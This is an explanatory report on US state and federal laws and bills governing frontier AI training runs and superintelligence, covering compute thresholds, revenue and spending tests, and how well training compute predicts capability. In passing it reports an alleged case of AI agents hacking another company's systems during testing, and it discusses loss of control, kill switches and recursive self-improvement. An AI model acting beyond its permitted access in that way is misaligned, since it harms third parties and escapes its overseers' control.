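# Do US AI laws and bills regulate very large training runs and superintelligence?

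## What the question asks, and the US laws and bills that bear on it

As of early December 2026, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have laws specifically about the most powerful AI systems, and there is no such federal law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require companies to publish plans and report accidents, but do not limit how large a system a company may train or how fast it may build the next one.

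Several proposals from the last weeks of 2026 would restrict the development of more powerful AI. California's SB 27 would let a state office limit the computing power that companies put into developing stronger AI, and AB 1 would let the same office order a company to suspend a model's training, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal body set bounds on how quickly AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. No legislature has passed any of these proposals, and enacted law mostly requires disclosure and leaves decisions about training to the companies.

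### One model, from plan to release

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the process that sets the weights. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody programs the model's abilities by hand, so the developer learns what the model can do mainly by testing it.

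Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A modern AI chip does roughly 10^15 of them a second (a 1 with fifteen zeros). A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American bills, would take one such chip about 3,200 years. It would take 100,000 chips working at 40 percent of their top speed about a month. The laws use the total number of operations, not the number per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mistakenly spells out FLOPs as operations "per second".

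A frontier model is one that a law or bill covers because it is among the most capable or most heavily trained. Each law or bill sets its own test for this. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started training one.

Suppose a company already sells one frontier model, A, and plans a successor, B.

During **planning**, staff choose B's size, collect the data, reserve the chips and test ideas on smaller models. An inspector at this stage would find only a plan, some small experiments and a large electricity contract.

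The main training run lasts weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, so usable versions of B exist before the run finishes. A second phase then uses worked examples and rewards to turn B from a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and carries out tasks.

**Testing.** Staff check what B can do, including whether it helps with weapons or breaks into computers. They may give outside testers early access. Testing starts on the saved copies while training is still under way, so it is hard to say which day B was finished.

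During **internal deployment**, the company's staff start using B, often well before the public can. B writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, and some of that work goes into model C.

**Public release.** The company offers B to customers through an app or a paid connection, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can still switch B off in the first case, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

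Companies keep adjusting models that are already on sale, and SB 27 has to account for this. The bill would require a company to wait before using a new model in its own AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the waiting period would start when the model's weights last changed.

The stages matter because a model can cause harm before release. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recently sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its models during testing and that its AI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law whose duties apply only to public release would do little to prevent an accident like the one alleged. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI,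 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter asking for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

Internal deployment is also where recursive self-improvement would happen, with AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do more of that research. In the example, B helps to build C, and C does a larger share of the work on D. This is a matter of degree, and people disagree about how near the full version is. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind SB 27, thinks it could possibly begin in 2027, but says "there is great uncertainty". Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a reading of the California bills, says it could well be less than a year away. Both want the bills to pass and give the short timeline as a reason to hurry.

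Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier model is defined by comparison with other models, so there will always be one, whereas superintelligence may or may not be developed. The route to it that most worries legislators is recursive self-improvement. Bills that use the word "superintelligence" define it differently.

### Three questions that people run together

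Asking whether US law regulates very large training runs and superintelligence raises at least three questions, and the answers can differ for the same law.

One question is whether the laws cover very large models at all, and the state laws plainly do. CSIS notes that American bills often use a high training compute threshold to identify the companies they cover, an approach taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The threshold usually determines only who must comply, but readers who see 10^26 operations in a statute commonly mistake it for regulation of training runs of that size. Similarly, a road law can restrict where trucks above a certain weight may drive without regulating how they are built.

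A law would regulate training itself if it required a company to get permission before starting a run, limited the run's size, or let an official order it to stop. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan that mentions training is much weaker. A law can also slow training without mentioning models. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would forbid building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a set of other protections. Fewer data centers would mean fewer chips for training. But one of those protections is federal approval of AI products before their *release*, which would apply after training rather than during it.

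A ban on superintelligence could leave every current training run unaffected, if nobody thinks the resulting model would qualify. A bill could also prevent superintelligence without naming it, by limiting the research that leads to it. SB 27 targets research of this kind. AB 1 would instead require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before internal use or release. The laws already in force address superintelligence only indirectly, if at all. Most of the state texts that CSIS compared include loss of control over AI among the catastrophic risks they are meant to prevent, meaning risks of mass deaths or very large damage.

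California's SB 53 covers the largest models but does little about how companies train them, and it addresses superintelligence only as one possible source of a catastrophe. "AI is unregulated" and "California regulates frontier AI" can therefore both sound right, depending on the question a person has in mind.

### Drafts, bills and laws

A discussion draft is a proposal that legislators publish to collect comments. It has no bill number, and no committee can vote on it. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stay. A bill becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and either the president or governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto.

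Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft on 4 June 2026. They wanted feedback before introducing anything, according to *US Federal* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper. On 23 July they and four cosponsors introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the original draft was 269 pages long and calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The bill then went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. By December Trahan had a revised version without Obernolte's name on it.

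A bill can also pass both chambers and still not become law. California's legislature approved SB 1047, a much stricter frontier bill, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bills that did become law changed before they were signed. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party testing, but the requirement was dropped before signature. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. People who judge a law by the bill its sponsor first announced will therefore tend to think the law is stricter than it is.

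In early December 2026 the main texts stood as follows.

| Text | Sponsor or legislature | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Signed September 2025 | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | Sen. Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores | Signed December 2025 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | Approved by June 2026 | Enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Introduced |
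| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors | 23 July 2026 | Introduced; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | By 4 December 2026 | Proposed |
| Secure AI Development Act | US Congress | By December 2026 | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Introduced |
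| Superintelligence ban | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) | By September 2026 | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Early December 2026 | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Outline 19 November 2026; draft early December | Discussion draft |
| California SB 27 | Sen. Josh Becker | 7 December 2026 | Introduced |
| California AB 1 | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | 7 December 2026 | Introduced |

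The federal and Californian proposals face very different timetables. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not become law by then lapses unless it is reintroduced. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that there was no timetable for a vote on the Sanders ban, a safety bill from Hawley or a kill-switch bill from Kennedy. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer seem to be preparing the SAFE AI Act with the next Congress in mind. When they published their outline, Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

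California's legislators, by contrast, introduced SB 27 and AB 1 on the first day of a new session, and will start serious work on them on 4 January. They also introduced other bills that day, including SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. SB 11 is probably the bill that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27's limits would begin on 1 April 2027.

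Congress could still undo what California does by passing a federal law that displaces state laws, which is called preemption. The draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. None of the three federal proposals that were new or revised in December (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE) would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

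### CAISI, the federal tester

Many of the federal texts would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time. CSIS sees the new name as part of a wider move away from the word "safety", and notes that Britain's AI Safety Institute also became the AI Security Institute.

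CAISI gets access to models through agreements with companies, which let its staff examine models before public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework for this kind of early access, which companies can legally decline to join.

CAISI is not a large agency either. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package that allowed it up to $10 million, which is one percent of the yearly research spending at which SB 27 would start to apply to a company. No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can reshape it largely as it likes. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft act would establish the center in statute and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director.

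The SAFE AI Act would turn CAISI from a testing partner into a regulator. The center's evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment, and it could require developers to keep to limits on the growth of capabilities.

The executive branch has acted before Congress has legislated. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. By December a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval to release an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Federal practice is easier to reverse than federal statute, but if they are right, it is also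 stricter.

### How many AI bills there are, and how few concern training

US legislators introduce many AI bills. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislatures, counts 107 in Congress in 2024. It counts 635 in the states in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 145 became law. For the present Congress, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports "dozens" in the two chambers, which is certainly an undercount.

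The 3 August 2026 edition of the law firm Steptoe's tracker lists one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. The tracker's first 40 entries cover all 27 bills in its section on civil liberties and consumers and the first 13 in its section on developers and deployers. They include that one law, two bills that had passed a single chamber, and 37 that had got no further than introduction. The two bills were the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety.

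None of the 40 would set a safety rule for training a frontier model. They deal with subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising, chatbots for minors, chip exports and sports betting. The moratorium on data centers comes closest. Several bills mention training in other contexts, so a search for the word would return many irrelevant bills. The TRAIN Act, for example, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer trained on their work. Steptoe says it selects its entries, so the 40 are only a sample. A second tracker, American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, opens with a similar mix of job training, parental controls, copyright notices and research prizes.

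There has been little movement since August. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The table lists nine federal bills about frontier models, counting the two versions of the FRONTIER Act separately. Kennedy's kill-switch bill would make ten. None is law. The states have three frontier laws, compared with 145 AI laws enacted in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts another 109 enacted in 2026 by 1 July. The ratio of frontier laws to AI laws is therefore a little over one in a hundred. It is rough, because the two totals come from different counters who may define "AI law" differently, but no plausible correction would make it large.

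Four of the fourteen texts in the table would clearly restrict training, its pace or its end product: the SAFE AI Act draft, SB 27, AB 1 and the Sanders ban. Others are harder to classify. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", as the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu puts it in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That requirement might apply to a model still in training, depending on how the bill defines a system and when its duties begin.

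## How bills decide which models and developers count as frontier

Whether one of these laws or bills covers a company depends on how many operations went into training its largest model and on the company's revenue or spending. The usual threshold for training is 10^26 operations, which legislators took from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The newest California bills use 10^25. The revenue and spending tests vary much more than the training thresholds, and they often determine which companies face serious duties.

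### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per weight per token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes four more operations per weight: a multiplication and an addition to calculate how the weight should change, and another pair to pass the error back to the previous layer. The formula leaves out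 some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, but it is accurate enough to distinguish 10^25 operations from 10^26.

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights, called the active parameters, to process any one token. Engineers count only these when estimating training compute. A model with several trillion weights can therefore take much less compute to train than its size suggests.

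Take a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters and 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A smaller model might have 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) tokens:

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The trillion-parameter model is above both thresholds. The 200-billion-parameter model used less than a fifth of 10^26 operations, so it falls outside all three state laws, the draft Great American AI Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It would still be a frontier model under SB 27, AB 1 and a federal bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic and leaked in October 2026.

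The July FRONTIER Act applies to a model trained with a large amount of computation only if it is also a foundation model. The bill defines foundation models as those trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A weather model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would probably not qualify.

### What goes into the count

The formula works well for pretraining, the main training run. The July FRONTIER Act also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", and SB 53 has a nearly identical clause. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training with rewards.

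Whether a law counts training done after pretraining can decide whether it covers a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that this later training took 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, a share that many observers expected to rise. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 15 percent of the total, the total is 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06 × 10^26 operations. That is over a 10^26 threshold, but a law that counted only pretraining would not cover the model.

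Ball and Ramakrishnan list several cases in which the right count is unclear:

- A company uses an existing model to write training examples for a new one. The operations spent on writing them might or might not count as training.
- A run crashes, and engineers restart it from a saved copy. If the repeated work counts, a company that had to redo an eighth of a 9 × 10^25 run would pass 10^26.
- Engineers try a new training technique on a model, and it does not improve the model.
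- A model keeps learning while customers use it, so training never clearly ends.
- A covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a successor with fewer than 10^26 operations.

States could settle these questions differently, so a model could count as frontier in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose a counting method that keeps them under the threshold, so regulators would have to audit the counts.

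Most of these problems matter only near the threshold, since a run of 5 × 10^26 operations is over it however the operations are counted. The more efficient successor is a harder problem because it could be stronger than the model that helped design it and still take well under 10^26 operations to train. A compute threshold could therefore miss the products of recursive self-improvement.

Startups often build on models that someone else trained. If a startup downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with a tiny amount of extra computation, the resulting model's total is above the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act probably would not make the startup a frontier developer, because it defines one as an entity that has itself trained, or started to train, a frontier model with that much computing power. But the Act also counts the original run toward the fine-tuned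 model's total, so a lawyer could argue that the startup qualifies.

### The tests compared

| Text | Training computation above | Revenue or spending test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 (AB 1 would lower this to 10^25) | Large developer: revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developer: revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Large developer: revenue above $500 million |
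| Great American AI Act, draft | 10^26 | Any frontier developer: revenue above $50 million. Large: above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10^26 | Frontier developer: none. Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | 10^25 | None reported |
| California SB 27 | 10^25 | Very large developer: more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development |

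The table omits three federal texts from December: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers each would give the government but do not state a coverage threshold for any of the three texts.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft Great American AI Act largely matches all three state laws in how it defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Under the draft, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to an article carried by ArcaMax. The main difference is that the draft exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws give some duties to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.

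A revenue floor of this kind leaves out laboratories that have raised a lot of money but sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The July FRONTIER Act removed the floor from its lowest tier and added spending tests to the higher ones.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the duties of each tier. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the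 government.

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Spending counts whether or not the company records it as an immediate expense, so a developer could not move to a lower tier by spreading the cost of its chips over several years in its accounts.

The laboratory without revenue is still lightly regulated, because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Suppose a company has trained the trillion-parameter model, spends $2 billion a year on research and has no sales. The draft Great American AI Act would not cover it. The July FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or pay for an audit. SB 53 would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one. Only SB 27, which tests spending and not revenue, would put it in the most heavily regulated group.

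### Unfinished runs, and who can change the number

The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, so a company can come under the law before its first large run ends. SB 53 uses similar wording and also counts computing power that the developer intends to use, which matters because nobody can tell from the first week of a run how large it will become. SB 27 seems narrower. Lifland and colleagues describe its very large developers as companies that have already trained at least one model above 10^25, so a newcomer halfway through its first such run would not yet qualify. Even when a law covers a developer during a run, that does not by itself mean the developer has any duties during the run.

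The texts also differ in how the threshold could change. The July FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to consider factors including advances in algorithms and hardware.

Cheaper hardware is an argument for raising the threshold, because it brings more companies over a fixed one. But the threshold may also need to be lowered, since better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. An Under Secretary who found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous could only leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress to act.

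The draft Great American AI Act would have the director of CAISI recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2028. California's SB 53 has a similar arrangement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the legislature would still have to change the statute. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). New York's RAISE Act lets the state write rules, but a general rulemaking power does not normally allow an agency to replace a number in the statute.

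### Would a threshold of 10^25 catch startups?

The threshold was debated publicly in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act.

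David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had the opposite complaint. In a post reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questioned whether 10^25 operations still marks the frontier and said the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

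A training run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $14 million in computing if a modern AI chip ran at 40 percent of its top speed and rented for $2 an hour. At that speed, the run would take about seven million chip-hours. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded startup can afford it today. If the price of computing halved twice, the same run would cost $3.5 million. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more and more companies, as Sacks says.

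Critics of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, raised the same objection, saying that its threshold of 10^26 would reach far beyond the frontier as computing became cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how legislators responded with an amendment that covered a model only if the computing used to train it also cost at least $100 million. Under a cost test, the amount of computing needed to qualify rises as computing gets cheaper. On the assumptions above, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million and would qualify, but it would no longer do so once the price of computing had halved.

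SB 53 instead uses a developer's annual revenue. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million threshold, expressly to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million.

One reply to Sacks is that tests like these already keep startups out, and it holds up well for SB 27. A company that trained the 200-billion-parameter model and spends $400 million a year on research would be over the 10^25 threshold but well below the $1 billion one, so the bill's limits on development would not apply to it. Cheaper computing would not change that, because it lowers the cost of a given run but not the spending threshold. A startup could still grow to spend more than $1 billion a year, but few people would consider a company of that size a startup.

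The reply is weaker where the lowest tier has no money test. If AB 1 lowers SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and leaves the rest of that tier alone, a startup with one model of that size would have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. Those duties would be a burden, though a much smaller one than the largest companies would face. Mowshowitz, who supports both AB 1 and SB 27, says their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, similarly says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses only on a handful of companies. That is a fair description of the bill's top tier, but its bottom tier covers anyone who trains a large enough model.

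Sacks's objection is persuasive against Anthropic's draft if 10^25 operations alone would bring a company under the main duties. Adding a spending test would address most of his objection without changing the compute threshold.

Lifland and colleagues worry that SB 27 will cover too few companies. By their reading, the $1 billion threshold counts only research and development spending on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company could run most of its experiments on models just below that size and keep its counted spending under $1 billion. They also doubt that the company would lose much by using smaller models, because algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model trained with less than 10^25 operations can outperform larger ones from several months earlier. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the 10^25 threshold.

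### Regulating the company instead of the model

If a model's size is hard to measure and easy to game, a law could instead apply to developers based on traits of the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the main case for this approach, called entity-based regulation, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House science office.

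In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The work must be aimed at broadly capable models, with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical person's. They offer this as an illustration and say legislators could choose another sum or count only spending on computing. Because the test doesn't depend on a developer having a model, a new company with $2 billion and a plan to spend most of it on such work this year would be covered before it had trained anything.

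Their argument is partly practical. The list of leading AI companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and a legislator without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than the details of its training methods. They count between five and ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. A high spending threshold would spare startups and let a small regulator concentrate on those few. They also doubt that training computation is a good guide to what a model can do, though this is disputed.

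The rest of the argument is that a rule covering each model trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss risks that do not belong to any one model. Spies might steal a company's method for training powerful models. An employee might sabotage its internal safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as a single large one, even though none of them comes near the threshold.

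Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI company is more like a bank than a drugmaker, because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time, since a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American law regulates the bank as a whole.

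Covering companies rather than models also avoids deciding what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, and demanding a full safety report for every small change would be absurd. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and separately before any decision likely to make its systems much more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject covering a model only once it shows dangerous abilities, because that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

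A developer could try to evade such a law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, for example by creating four that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that this kind of split would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. The July FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by adding up the revenue and spending of affiliates.

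Deciding which spending counts is harder. Carmakers and online retailers also spend heavily on AI, and a law that counted all of it would cover companies that have never trained a general-purpose model. A narrower definition would encourage the kind of relabelling that Lifland and colleagues expect under SB 27. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by testing both the company and its models. It can define AI spending very broadly because a company must also have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26, which few carmakers have done. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based mainly on the company but say that a mixed test could be a sensible intermediate step. Every text in the table except Anthropic's draft uses a mixed test.

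A law can be strict or lenient under either kind of test. A company-based law, for example, could leave training unregulated or control it closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection and site licences used for nuclear power, and do not choose among them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main concern about a spending threshold is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model spends $60 million a year, and its model turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons. Neither a $1 billion spending threshold nor a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because their systems would pose the newest risks. To address the risks from other developers' models, they suggest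 large public investment in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse, but they admit they have no very good answer for how the law should treat developers behind the frontier.

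## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

How soon dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models depends on how closely a model's abilities follow the computation used to train it. Every compute threshold is based on the assumption that they follow it fairly closely. This assumption is good for the largest models at any one time, much weaker for small models, and weaker still for models trained a year or more apart.

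### The case for counting operations

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before the run starts, when there is no model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold can therefore trigger an audit or a risk assessment before training begins. Such a threshold also exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each only once or twice a year. Training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

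*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how training compute relates to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With the developer and release period held fixed, ten times more training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50 percent would be expected to score about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

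One exam is a narrow measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. For models built with the same methods and data, they use this equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's ability, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, among which it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 and averaged 0.168. At that average, ten times more compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the same scale, so ten times more compute, with nothing else changed, produces a little over a third of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

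The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, so the gap between the two thresholds in American bills, 10^25 and 10^26, equals about eight months of progress at the frontier.

When a company does not disclose a model's size, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. In a check on models of known size, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is fairly small, given that the models differed in size by a factor of more than fifty.

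### Where the relation is strong and where it is weak

Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but for only 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models in the study. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each operation as others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore differ in capability as much as if one had used about 40 times as many, while the thresholds in the bills differ only by a factor of ten.

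The frontier figure depends partly on guesses about models whose developers publish little. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 operations to train (about 4 × 10^27), which is far above the threshold in the state laws. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, about sixty times lower and below the threshold. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose sizes came from the doubtful source, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly all the leading models are now reasoning models.

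So a compute threshold is a reasonable way to find the most capable models of a given year, but a poor way to rank the rest.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so each year it takes fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. If that number falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ r^t after t years. With r = 3, the number will be 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and will drop below 10^25 after about 2.1 years.

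Until recently, the usual estimate was that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. This estimate goes back to a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a 2024 study, for a yearly factor of between two and six.

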